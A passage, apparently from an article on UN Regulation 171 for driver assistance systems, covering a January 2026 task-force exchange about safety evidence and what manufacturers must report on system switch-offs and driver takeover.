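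Data from the road could replace part of this testing. In January 2026, China's representative asked whether there was evidence that the earlier versions of Regulation 171 provided sufficient safety. The head of the task force replied that each new series adds uses and is not meant to correct safety deficiencies, which did not answer the question. Manufacturers must report each year how often their systems switch themselves off because of a failure or an exceeded boundary. They do not have to report how long drivers then took to steer or whether the car left its lane, though an authority can agree with the manufacturer on additional data. With this information, regulators could check whether the reaction times assumed at approval match those of real drivers.
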